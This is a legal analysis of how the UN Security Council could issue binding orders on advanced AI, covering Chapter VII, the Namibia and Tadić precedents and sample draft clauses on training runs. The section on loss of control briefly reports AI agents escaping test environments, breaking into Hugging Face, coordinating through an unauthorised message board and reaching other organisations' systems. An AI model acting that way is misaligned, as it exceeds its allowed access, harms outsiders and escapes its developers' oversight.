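# Binding UN Security Council action on advanced AI: legal powers, precedents and politics

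## The Security Council, Chapter VII and the dangers of advanced AI

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can order sanctions, send inspectors and authorise the use of force, and every UN member has agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. The Council has held debates on artificial intelligence since 2023, and in 2026 it heard the heads of several AI companies describe the technology's risks.

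### Members and votes

Five states hold permanent seats: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot serve two terms in a row. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave at the end of 2026. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay until the end of 2027, according to UN News' *Five countries elected to serve on UN Security Council* (2025). Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe join on 1 January 2027, according to News On AIR's *Five countries elected non-permanent members of UN Security Council* (2026). A third of the Council therefore changes every January, so diplomats may negotiate a text with some members in the autumn and need the votes of others in the new year.

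Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, procedural decisions of the Security Council need nine votes and cannot be vetoed. These include putting a subject on the agenda and inviting an outside speaker, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), published by the independent group Security Council Report. So no single permanent member can keep AI off the agenda or stop a scientist from being invited to speak.

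Every other decision, including one to impose sanctions or authorise force, needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Such a vote against is called a veto, though the Charter never uses the word. The five permanent members also need the votes of at least four elected members to pass anything, and seven elected members can block any text by withholding theirs.

An abstention by a permanent member is not a veto, although Article 27 of the Charter calls for the permanent members' "concurring votes", which reads as if all five must vote yes. Early Council practice settled the question. In August 1947 the British representative announced an abstention on Indonesia and asked the Council not to treat it as a veto. The Council's Syrian president replied that "concurring votes" meant the votes of the permanent members who took part, and no member objected. *Five members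 belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure, quotes the exchange. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can therefore abstain and let it pass, as the UN explains in *Voting System*.

### Resolutions and presidential statements

The Council adopts a resolution if it receives at least nine votes and no veto. It uses resolutions to impose sanctions, appoint investigators and authorise force. For a presidential statement, all fifteen members negotiate a text until none of them objects. The president, an office that rotates monthly, then reads it out. Security Council Report counts both resolutions and presidential statements as formal decisions of the Council. Press statements also need every member's agreement, but they are not decisions.

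A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution but can be harder to get, because any of the fifteen members can block it, including elected members with no veto. On 11 September 2026, for instance, the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. According to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members had reportedly held tense talks over which groups to name and new language on technology.

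### Chapter VI and Chapter VII

The Charter gives the Council different powers for disputes that might turn dangerous and for situations that already threaten the peace.

Chapter VI, Articles 33 to 38, covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. The parties must first try to settle a dispute by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. The Council may investigate, recommend a procedure and, if the parties fail, recommend terms of settlement. In 1947, after two British destroyers struck mines off the Albanian coast, the Council recommended that Britain and Albania take the case to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. A government that blamed a foreign AI developer for harm on its territory could also bring the dispute to the Council, which could send a fact-finding mission without first declaring a threat to the peace.

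Chapter VII, Articles 39 to 51, is where the Council can compel. Its core is a sequence of four articles.

Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Security Council Report describes this determination as a political decision and a gateway to the same tools, whichever of the three the Council finds. In practice the Council relies mostly on "threat to the peace", because it is the broadest term and does not require an attack to have happened. Once the Council has made its finding, it may recommend or order measures.

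Article 40 allows the Council to call for provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse while it considers what else to do. These measures do not affect the parties' legal rights or claims, but the Council must take account of any failure to comply. A call to suspend the training of an AI system while outside experts examined it would fit this article well.

Article 41 covers measures that do not involve armed force. Its examples, written in 1945, include interrupting economic relations, rail, sea and air links, and postal, telegraphic and radio communication, as well as breaking off diplomatic relations. The list is not exhaustive. The Council has mostly used the article for economic sanctions, citing it by name in resolutions on North Korea and Iran. The phrase "partial interruption of economic relations" is broad enough to cover an embargo on any traded good, including computer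 chips.

Under Article 42, the Council may authorise force, including blockades and operations by air, sea or land, if it considers that Article 41 measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be inadequate" allow the Council to authorise force without trying sanctions first. It may entrust the task to all UN members or only to some.

Two further differences between Chapters VI and VII matter for AI. First, Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and a government could well argue that regulating its own technology companies is such a matter. But the same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Second, a Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, though members have largely ignored this duty for decades.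 Chapter VII has no such rule, so a permanent member may vote on measures aimed at itself, and veto them.

### The dangers put to the Council

Speakers have raised many concerns about AI in the Council. At an open debate on 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of algorithms that help choose targets in war, AI-driven falsehoods and the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Many of these concerns are about the military use of fairly ordinary AI. The most advanced systems raise three other dangers: misuse by non-state actors, a dangerous project run by a state or company, and loss of control.

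**Misuse by non-state actors** means a terrorist group, criminal gang or individual using a capable AI model to do harm that was previously beyond them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the Council the example of biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports France's broader argument that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expert knowledge easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, where the same knowledge has both peaceful and harmful uses. Of the three dangers, this is the most familiar to the Council because it resembles the terrorism and weapons smuggling that the Council has dealt with for decades.

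**A dangerous project** is one that a state or company deliberately pursues and that other states regard as a threat because of what the system could do or how poorly its developer has secured it. Speakers have raised this danger with the Council indirectly. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named "concentration of power" as a major threat. At a Council debate in September 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, a speaker warned of a disproportionate concentration of economic, political or military power. That danger is related but different, since a careful developer could still gain enormous power, and a careless one could endanger everybody without gaining any. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed dangerous projects more directly when he told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong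 evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. By that standard, a developer that went ahead without such evidence would be running a dangerous project.

**Loss of control** means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. This worry was largely theoretical when the Council first discussed AI, but it became less so in 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic has reported four cases in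 which its models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. None of these episodes involved a system that nobody could stop, but they show agents from leading companies leaving the bounds their developers had set and harming outsiders, which is how a real loss of control could begin.

The dangers call for different kinds of order because a different party is responsible for each. To counter misuse, the Council would have to order all states to police their own territory. A dangerous project has a known owner and location, so the Council could direct its order at one government or firm. An AI system out of control cannot be subjected to asset freezes or travel bans, so any order would have to go to the owners of the machines it runs on. Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the Council as designed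 for "identifiable actors" and "attributable conduct", which makes this last case awkward for it.

### What frontier AI runs on

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is software, but making it takes a great deal of industrial equipment and infrastructure, which states can count, embargo, inspect or switch off.

Developers train a frontier model on many thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. The processing power of these chips is called compute. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. An embargo on chips could therefore target a few points in the supply chain, though China has been building a supply chain of its own.

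The chips sit in data centres, which are the size of large warehouses and have heavy cooling equipment. The biggest ones use as much electricity as a city and need a major grid connection or their own power plant. Data centres are hard to hide from satellites, inspectors can walk through them, and a government can cut their power.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to control than the hardware used to produce them. Anyone with a copy can run the model, which takes far less hardware than training it did. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can send the file across a border over the internet, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Controls on chips, buildings and power are therefore strongest before training ends. Once copies of the weights have spread, there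 may be no single place to inspect or shut down.

### Why people look to the Council

States usually make international rules by treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Ratification can take years, and the state hosting the most worrying AI project is free to stay out. A Security Council decision, if worded to be binding, applies to all 193 UN members at once without ratification, because they have already agreed under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out such decisions. Under Article 103, that duty also prevails over their obligations under any other treaty. The General Assembly, where every member has a seat, can only recommend measures to keep the peace.

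The Council has not used these powers on AI, and by early December 2026 it had adopted no resolution on the subject. The United Kingdom convened its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened another in September 2025, and in September 2026 France convened the first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Members have also held informal sessions. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) blames the shortage of formal texts on new technology on divisions among states, above all the permanent members.

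What the Council could do about advanced AI depends on both law and politics. The Charter determines which orders the Council could give, to whom, and on what finding. A resolution would also need at least nine votes, with no permanent member voting against it. Even if the Council had full authority to close a data centre, it might never have the votes to do so, though all fifteen members could still support a text that obliges nobody to do anything.

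## Which Security Council decisions bind states

A Security Council text creates a legal duty only if it contains a decision. Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members promise to obey the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". The Charter does not define a decision or prescribe the words for making one. Lawyers agree that the Council can bind states under Chapter VII, but disagree about whether it can do so outside that chapter. The disagreement matters for AI because Council members might accept firm language about a dangerous project while refusing to call the project a threat to the peace.

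### The Namibia opinion

The leading authority concerns South West Africa, now Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory since 1920 under a mandate, a form of trusteeship, from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate over because of South Africa's conduct there, but South Africa stayed. In 1969 the Security Council called upon it to withdraw, first immediately and then by 4 October. In resolution 276 of 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon all states to avoid dealings inconsistent with that finding, but did not invoke Chapter VII. Later that year it asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences South Africa's continued presence had for states.

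In its 1971 advisory opinion *Namibia (S.W. Africa)*, the International Court of Justice found that Article 25 is not limited to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Court reasoned that Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without restriction and stands outside Chapter VII, directly after the article on the Council's general responsibility for peace. Articles 48 and 49 already oblige states to carry out Chapter VII measures, so Article 25 would add nothing if it covered only those measures. The Court also rejected opponents' argument that the Council had in any case merely exhorted states to act.

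In response to the complaint about exhortation, the court said that whether the Council has used its power to bind depends, case by case, on the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions invoked and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal consequences. The court applied this test in a single paragraph and cited only one fact, that the preamble of a 1969 Council resolution referred to members' obligations under Article 25. The judges found by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave, and by 11 to 4 that other UN members had to recognise the illegality of its presence and avoid dealings that implied it was lawful. The duty to carry out a binding decision extends to states that voted against it and to those with no seat on the Council.

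The British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice, dissenting from the opinion (International Court of Justice, 1971), read the closing words of Article 25, "in accordance with the present Charter", as a limit. He argued that if every Council decision were binding, those words would be superfluous and Article 25 would conflict with Chapter VI, which provides for recommendations. In his view, only Chapter VII, and possibly Chapter VIII on regional organisations, gives the Council power to bind states, and the Council cannot enlarge that power by citing Article 25. He also worried that governments could present almost any acute controversy as a latent threat to peace. The French judge André Gros, in another dissent (International Court of Justice, 1971), wrote that a distant effect on peace does not turn the Council into a "world government".

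Each side accused the other of making part of the Charter redundant. The majority has the better answer. The closing words of Article 25 still have a purpose if they require the Council to respect the Charter's voting rules and limits, and a recommendation under Chapter VI remains non-binding because it is not a decision. But the dissenters' position is still a practical guide to drafting, because advisory opinions do not themselves bind states and governments still point to a missing reference to Chapter VII when they want to play down a resolution.

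### "Decides", "demands", "calls upon" and "urges"

Two pairs of resolutions show how the Council's choice of verb can affect whether a state is bound. In January 1992 the Council "urged" Libya to respond fully to requests over the bombing of two airliners, including Pan Am flight 103, which exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland. The requests included surrendering the suspects for trial. When Libya did not comply, the Council, acting under Chapter VII, found on 31 March that this failure was a threat to the peace and "decided" that Libya must comply with the same requests. The Council moved the other way with Iran. In 2010 it "decided" that Iran "shall not" undertake activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. In 2015, after the nuclear deal, it "called upon" Iran not to undertake activity related to missiles designed to deliver such weapons. Iran later maintained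 that its missile tests broke no obligation.

But the verb does not always show whether a paragraph is binding. "Calls upon" usually introduces a recommendation, yet the court in the Namibia case held that states had to obey paragraphs that began with it. "Demands" is even harder to classify, a problem governments encountered in 2024.

On 25 March 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2728 by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The Diakonia IHL Centre's *The Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire in Gaza* (2024) records that it demanded an immediate ceasefire for the month of Ramadan "respected by all parties". It also demanded the release of all hostages. American officials called the resolution non-binding the same day. The Jakarta Post's *US stand on Gaza resolution lacks legal standing* (2024) quotes their argument that it lacked "binding provisions"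 and put no new requirements on the parties. South Korea, which had voted in favour, doubted its legal force because it contained neither the word "decide" nor a reference to Chapter VII. By contrast, the elected members' representatives told reporters that all Council resolutions are binding, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That claim is too broad, since a resolution may contain only recommendations.

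The legal scholar Hannah Birkenkötter made a better argument in Verfassungsblog's *Why Today’s UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (2024). The Council uses "decides" for things it can bring about itself, such as a peacekeeping mission. It cannot bring about a ceasefire itself, so it has to demand one from the people fighting. And if "calls upon" was enough to bind states in the Namibia case, the stronger "demands" should be enough too. These arguments did not change Washington's position. When a reporter asked the State Department spokesman whether he expected Israel to announce a ceasefire because of the resolution, he answered "I do not", according to Justice in Conflict's *The Ceasefire Resolution at the UN Security Council* (2024).

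On 11 March 2026 the Council adopted resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions (UN Security Council, *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, 2026). The resolution demanded that Iran immediately halt its attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan, and again did not expressly invoke Chapter VII. This time the United States voted in favour, but Safia Southey pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) that it could hardly rely on the text's authority after dismissing the same verb, "demand", in 2024. The case for binding force is somewhat stronger than in 2024, because the Council also determined that Iran's strikes were "a serious threat to international peace and security", which comes close to the wording of Article 39.

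Southey also summarises the scholarly dispute. Eirik Bjorge holds that "demands" is mandatory and cites a resolution of July 2006 on North Korean missile tests, while Eran Sthoeger gives much more weight to a link with Chapter VII. The North Korean example can also be used against Bjorge's view. Three months after demanding that the country suspend its missile programme, the Council acted under Chapter VII and "decided" that North Korea "shall" suspend it. The Council may only have been restating its demand more forcefully, but drafters who were sure that "demands" was binding would have had less reason to change the wording.

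### Whom a resolution addresses

A binding resolution can leave open who has to obey it. The International Court of Justice dealt with this question in *Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010), usually known as the Kosovo opinion. The Security Council had placed Kosovo, then a Serbian province, under UN administration in resolution 1244 of 1999. Kosovo's leaders declared independence in February 2008, and the General Assembly asked the court whether they had broken international law. The judges answered, by ten votes to four, that they had not.

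The court said that interpreting a resolution may involve looking at what Council members said when they adopted it, other resolutions on the same issue, and how UN bodies and the affected states behaved afterwards. Statements made around a vote can therefore have legal consequences. A government that wants an AI resolution to be binding should say in the chamber that it is, and should respond to any member that says it is not.

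The judges noted that resolution 1244 mostly created obligations and authorisations for member states and UN bodies. The Council made only two demands of others: that armed Kosovo Albanian groups stop fighting and disarm, and that "all concerned" cooperate with the war crimes tribunal. It had addressed the Kosovo Albanian leadership by name in earlier resolutions, but did not do so in resolution 1244, which also did not mention a declaration of independence. The judges contrasted this with a resolution on Cyprus, adopted 19 days later, in which the Council set out conditions for the island's permanent status. They did not read resolution 1244 as prohibiting a declaration of independence.

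The Council can address a non-state actor, but it has to make that intention clear. Birkenkötter concludes that the Council's 2024 demand to release hostages bound Hamas as well as Israel, since Hamas was holding them. An AI company's position is less certain, because only UN members made the promise in Article 25. The Council could name a developer and demand that it stop training a model, but the legal basis for a direct duty on the company would be open to dispute, so it would be safer to order states to stop the training.

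### Other treaties and domestic jurisdiction

A government that received such an order might argue that another treaty protected its conduct. Libya made this argument in the Lockerbie dispute, which tested the priority that Article 103 gives to Charter duties.

Libya relied on the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft, which requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite or prosecute. Libya said it had opened its own inquiry and that its law forbade extraditing its nationals. On 3 March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice to protect its rights under the convention against British and American pressure. Hearings closed on 28 March, and three days later the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. On 14 April the court refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5 in *Questions of Interpretation and Application of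 the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992). It found that the duty to carry out Council decisions appeared to cover the new resolution, and that under Article 103 this duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention. It made a matching order, by the same vote, in Libya's case against the United States.

These were interim orders, and the judges expressly left the final legal effect of the resolution undecided. Libya had also argued that the Council's finding of a threat to the peace was a pretext for avoiding the convention. As the international lawyer Thomas Franck observed, the court could have suspended the sanctions until it had examined that claim. The court never ruled on the claim because the parties dropped the cases in 2003.

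Under Article 103, a state could carry out a binding embargo on AI chips even if a trade agreement promised its partner open access to them. This would not help a state that stopped exports because the Council "urged" it to, since the article gives priority only to obligations and urging does not create one. The article also does not mention private contracts, which are not agreements between states. The UN Security Council (1992) covered those in the Libya resolution by calling upon all states to apply the measures regardless of any contract, licence or permit granted before 15 April. Drafters of an AI embargo would want a similar paragraph, because developers often order chips and rent data centres years ahead.

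A government might also object under Article 2(7) that its AI industry is a domestic matter, but a training run that endangers other countries is hard to call domestic. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the present court's predecessor, advised that what counts as domestic depends on the development of international relations. Article 2(7) also exempts "enforcement measures under Chapter VII", though this exemption may be narrower than governments assume. It clearly covers sanctions and force under Articles 41 and 42, but less clearly covers provisional measures under Article 40, such as a call to pause training. It would not cover a binding decision made outside Chapter VII, like the one on Namibia. These limits are a strong reason to use Article 41 for an order about how a state regulates its own companies.

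### From the Council to a company

Security Council Report notes that much of the world's digital infrastructure is privately owned. Most of the leading AI developers are also private companies. A Council decision normally applies to these companies through national law.

In the United States the main route is the UN Participation Act of 1945. Once the Council has decided on measures under Article 41, the president "may" apply them through any agency, regardless of other laws (*United Nations Participation Act*, as reproduced by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office). The president can act within days. The Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda on 17 May 1994, and on 26 May President Clinton signed the order giving it effect, which made it illegal under American law for dealers to ship weapons there. He relied on the Participation Act and two export-control laws, according to the order's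 text on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site.

The European Union is not a UN member, but its member states usually carry out UN sanctions together. Their governments adopt a joint foreign-policy decision and then a regulation, which applies to every company in the EU without further legislation. National authorities punish violations, and people under sanctions have challenged such regulations in court. In China, the commerce ministry and customs administration have carried out Council resolutions by issuing notices that ban imports such as North Korean coal.

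A state that has no suitable law is still in breach of the Charter, because gaps in national law are no excuse under international law. The company, however, may have done nothing illegal at home. After the Namibia opinion, campaigners sued to stop the US government from dealing with South Africa over seal furs from Namibia. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that private citizens could not enforce the Council's resolution without a statute to implement it.

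States have also refused outright to comply. In 1971 Congress passed a law that allowed American firms to import chromium from Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, despite a UN embargo that the United States had voted for. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), which OpenJurist's *22 U.S.C. § 287C* lists as the leading case on the Participation Act, the judges recognised the breach but held that Congress had the power to authorise it. Congress restored the ban in 1977. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*, provides for a foreign government to certify that imported steel contains no Rhodesian chromium. A chip embargo might need similar certification. African governments later defied part of the sanctions on Libya, including the flight ban, and the president of Niger flew to Tripoli, according to South African History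 Online.

If a state refuses to comply with a binding decision, the Council can impose further measures, but only by another vote. A veto is likely if the state is a permanent member or is protected by one.

### Three clauses on AI training runs

Suppose the Council wanted to halt the largest training runs for frontier models. Its drafters could write any of these clauses, with a size threshold in an annex:

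- "*Urges* all States and AI developers to suspend training runs above the threshold."
- "*Recalling* Article 25 of the Charter, *demands* that all States suspend training runs above the threshold."
- "*Determining* that such training runs constitute a threat to the peace, and *acting* under Article 41 of the Charter, *decides* that all States shall prevent any person under their jurisdiction from carrying out a training run above the threshold."

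The "urges" clause is a recommendation. It names developers, but in words that oblige nobody, and nothing in the Charter provisions cited suggests otherwise.

The "demands" clause is the disputed case. Its wording is strong, and it cites the article that the court relied on in the Namibia case. If its sponsors announced that they meant to bind states and nobody contradicted them, the court would probably find it binding. If one major power called it non-binding after the vote, the 2024 argument would resume. Fitzmaurice would have called it a recommendation whatever anyone announced. The clause would also leave states free to object that the matter falls within their domestic jurisdiction, and it would not trigger the American statute, which depends on Article 41.

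The "decides" clause binds every UN member under both the court's test and Fitzmaurice's, provided the finding of a threat is lawful. It overrides conflicting treaties and has the best claim to the exemption in Article 2(7). But it might not reach an American laboratory. PolicyRisk's *Economic and Communication Sanctions Pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution* summarizes the Participation Act as covering economic ties and communications between a foreign country or its people and the United States. That fits a ban on selling chips abroad far better than a ban on an American company training its own model in Texas. To enforce the training ban, the president would have to find authority in another statute or ask Congress for a new one. Until then, the company could continue training lawfully under US law, and the United States would be in breach of the Charter.

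## Whether AI development can be a threat to the peace

A government that wanted to resist a Council order to stop AI training runs would probably first challenge the Council's finding under Article 39. Two of that article's three categories fit AI development poorly. An act of aggression usually means a serious use of military force by one state against another. *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (de Souza Dias, 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that every breach of the peace the Council has found so far was an armed confrontation, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The remaining category is a "threat to the peace", and the Center on International Cooperation identifies how the phrase applies to AI as one of five gaps in the Council's readiness for the technology.

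### An undefined phrase

The Charter's drafters deliberately left "threat to the peace" undefined. Early proposals would have let the Council find a threat if attempts to settle a dispute had failed, or if a party had ignored the outcome. The negotiators dropped this link to dispute settlement because they thought it would restrict the Council's discretion, as Pobjie recounts in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate* (2021).

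The Council has used that freedom widely. De Souza Dias lists terrorism, piracy, arms trafficking, food crises, epidemics and drug trafficking among the things it has treated as threats. She finds one limit in the Council's practice, which is that every threat has had at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or physical harm to people, objects or the environment. She is unsure whether damage to data alone would qualify, though she expects it might in future.

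Most of the dangers that speakers have raised in the Council would pass this test. An AI system that shuts down hospitals or helps somebody make a pathogen does physical harm. Mass unemployment caused by AI would pass only with a further argument about how it would lead to violence.

Lawyers disagree about whether the political nature of an Article 39 finding leaves the Council free to call anything a threat.

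### Tadić and the limits of discretion

The best-known ruling on the question comes from a criminal case. In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to create the ICTY, a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The first defendant to stand trial there, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court.

In August 1995 the trial judges refused to consider the argument. According to the case digest *Chapter VII. Decisions and Advisory Opinions of International Tribunals*, they held that the Council's finding of a threat in Yugoslavia was political and "non-justiciable", meaning no court could rule on it. On 2 October the appeals judges disagreed. They said a court may examine whether a Council act is lawful if the court's own jurisdiction depends on the answer. They then examined the tribunal's creation and upheld it.

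The appeals judges reasoned that the Council's powers have limits because a treaty created it. Article 24 of the Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles, set out in Articles 1 and 2. The judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than aggression, but said the Council's power to find one is "not a totally unfettered discretion", because any finding must at least stay within the Purposes and Principles.

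The passage on limits is influential, but it did not decide the case, because the judges never had to apply the limit. A war was under way in Yugoslavia, and even if it was purely internal, the Council had long treated civil wars as threats to the peace, as in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia. Tadić had also stopped contesting the Council's finding by the time of the appeal.

Scholars had argued about the point for decades. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen wrote in 1950 that it was "completely within the discretion" of the Council to decide what is a threat to the peace. The Charter gives this view some support. Article 39 leaves the finding to the Council and provides no appeal. The first purpose in Article 1 is to prevent and remove threats to the peace, so a Council that honestly believes it faces a threat will nearly always be acting within the Charter's purposes. Article 1 also mentions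 "justice and international law", but applies the phrase to the peaceful settlement of disputes, not to collective measures against threats.

Those who favour legal limits reply that states gave the Council its powers for a particular job, not to relabel anything it dislikes. Critics whom Pobjie cites warn that the choice of label can become "unpredictable and arbitrary". Some lawyers find a further limit outside the Charter in peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside even by treaty, such as the bans on genocide and torture. They argue that since states cannot agree to break these rules, they cannot have empowered the Council to order them to do so. Elihu Lauterpacht, sitting as a judge in Bosnia's genocide case at the International Court of Justice in 1993, wrote that the priority Article 103 gives to Council decisions cannot extend to a conflict with a peremptory norm.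 He was concerned about a UN arms embargo that had left Bosnia less able to defend its people. As that example suggests, peremptory norms restrict what the Council orders more than what it may call a threat.

The appeals judges have the stronger argument in principle, but the limit they describe would rarely prevent a finding that AI threatens the peace. It might rule out a pretext, such as declaring a foreign company's AI project a threat because it was beating Council members' own companies in the market. That would be hard to reconcile with the sovereign equality of states, one of the Charter's Principles. An honest finding based on disputed evidence would almost certainly survive. Even a pretextual finding might stand for years, since no court has a general power to review the Council's decisions. Libya alleged that the Council's finding over Lockerbie was a pretext and never got a ruling.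 In practice, the main restraint on a finding is what Council members can persuade each other to accept, and they argue from what the Council has accepted before.

### How the Council has worded its findings

Pobjie distinguishes a "threat to the peace" in Article 39 from "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" in Chapter VI, and suggests that Article 39 requires a more probable danger and more serious damage.

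The Council often uses a third phrase, "threat to international peace and security". This phrase can support enforcement if the rest of the resolution makes clear that the Council intends enforcement. Pobjie groups the phrase with the Chapter VI formula, but the Council used it in resolutions on Somalia in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994, and acted under Chapter VII in both.

**Weapons proliferation, 1992.** On 31 January 1992 the Security Council held its first meeting of heads of state and government, including presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin and the Chinese premier Li Peng. The *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992) records their agreed statement that the spread of all weapons of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The members also promised to work against the spread of technology for researching or producing such weapons.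 The British prime minister, John Major, who read out the statement, told reporters that its polite language had "a hard cutting edge" for states that broke their obligations.

The leaders treated a general trend, the spread of a capability, as a threat in itself, without naming a country or citing an attack. But their statement imposed no obligations, and the Council did not make a similar finding under Chapter VII until 2004, in resolution 1540.

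Another passage in the 1992 statement looks even more useful for arguing that AI can be a threat to the peace, but a diplomat who wanted to keep AI out of the Council could quote it too. The leaders counted "non-military sources of instability", such as economic and ecological problems, among the threats to peace, then immediately passed these problems to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies".

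In early October 2006 North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear device. The Security Council responded with a presidential statement, quoted by Pobjie, that a test "would represent a clear threat to international peace and security". North Korea carried out the test three days later. The Council then determined that there was a clear threat and imposed sanctions under Article 41. It was willing to call a specific act a threat before it happened, but it imposed sanctions only afterwards.

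Resolution 2177, adopted unanimously on 18 September 2014 in response to the Ebola outbreak, is the clearest precedent for a threat that nobody intended. The Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak in Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" (full text in United Nations, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)*, 2014). It based this partly on future risk, warning that "unless contained", the outbreak might lead to more civil unrest and a worse security climate.

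Lawyers disagree about whether this was an Article 39 finding. Pobjie argues that it was not, because the Council avoided the exact words "threat to the peace". That argument is weak on its own, given the Somalia and Rwanda resolutions and the Council's use of "determining", which echoes the verb in Article 39. The rest of the resolution supports her view better. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII. It encouraged, urged and called on governments to act, but "decided" only to keep the matter on its agenda. The resolution therefore shows that the Council can describe a disease in the language of Chapter VII, but not that members would have accepted binding orders on that basis.

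**COVID-19, 2020.** Six years later the Council used weaker words for a far deadlier outbreak. In resolution 2532 the UN Security Council (2020) said only that it was "considering" that the extent of the pandemic was "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". It also demanded a ceasefire in all conflicts on its agenda. ESIL Reflections' *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* classifies the text as a recommendation under Chapter VI. Pobjie thinks it may rest instead on the Council's general responsibility for peace under Article 24. In that case the demand could be binding, but the Council could not enforce it with sanctions or troops.

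COVID-19 had killed more than half a million people by the day of the vote, and Ebola fewer than 3,000 by the day of resolution 2177, so the severity of the disease cannot explain why Ebola got the stronger formula. Politics explains it better. In 2014, 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution, a record at the time. In 2020 the United States and China quarrelled for months before the Council could adopt anything. Pobjie cites the scholar Nigel White's view that such terms are often "labels" that reflect the political climate in the Council. For AI, this means strong evidence would not guarantee strong wording, and drafters might have to settle for "likely to endanger".

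### Terrorists with AI-enabled weapons

The Council could most easily justify finding a threat to the peace when non-state groups use AI to acquire weapons. The 1992 statement and resolution 1540 already treat weapons proliferation as a threat, and neither depends on a particular attack.

States have warned that AI could lower the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons, according to Security Council Report. Council members would need evidence that AI models give real help to people who could not otherwise build such weapons. Test results from developers or government institutes could provide it, but a foiled plot in which the planners had relied on a model would probably persuade more governments.

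The analogy with proliferation weakens if the Council treats the AI model itself as the threat. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, and a nerve agent has few peaceful uses. A model that can explain virology to a terrorist can also explain it to a medical student, and no treaty defines an "AI-enabled weapon". Drafters could avoid this difficulty with a narrower clause:

- "*Determining* that the acquisition of biological weapons by non-state actors with the assistance of AI constitutes a threat to international peace and security".

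This clause is legally safe because it adds little. Resolution 1540 already covers biological weapons, however a terrorist group obtains them. The clause would mostly serve as a basis for new duties on AI developers.

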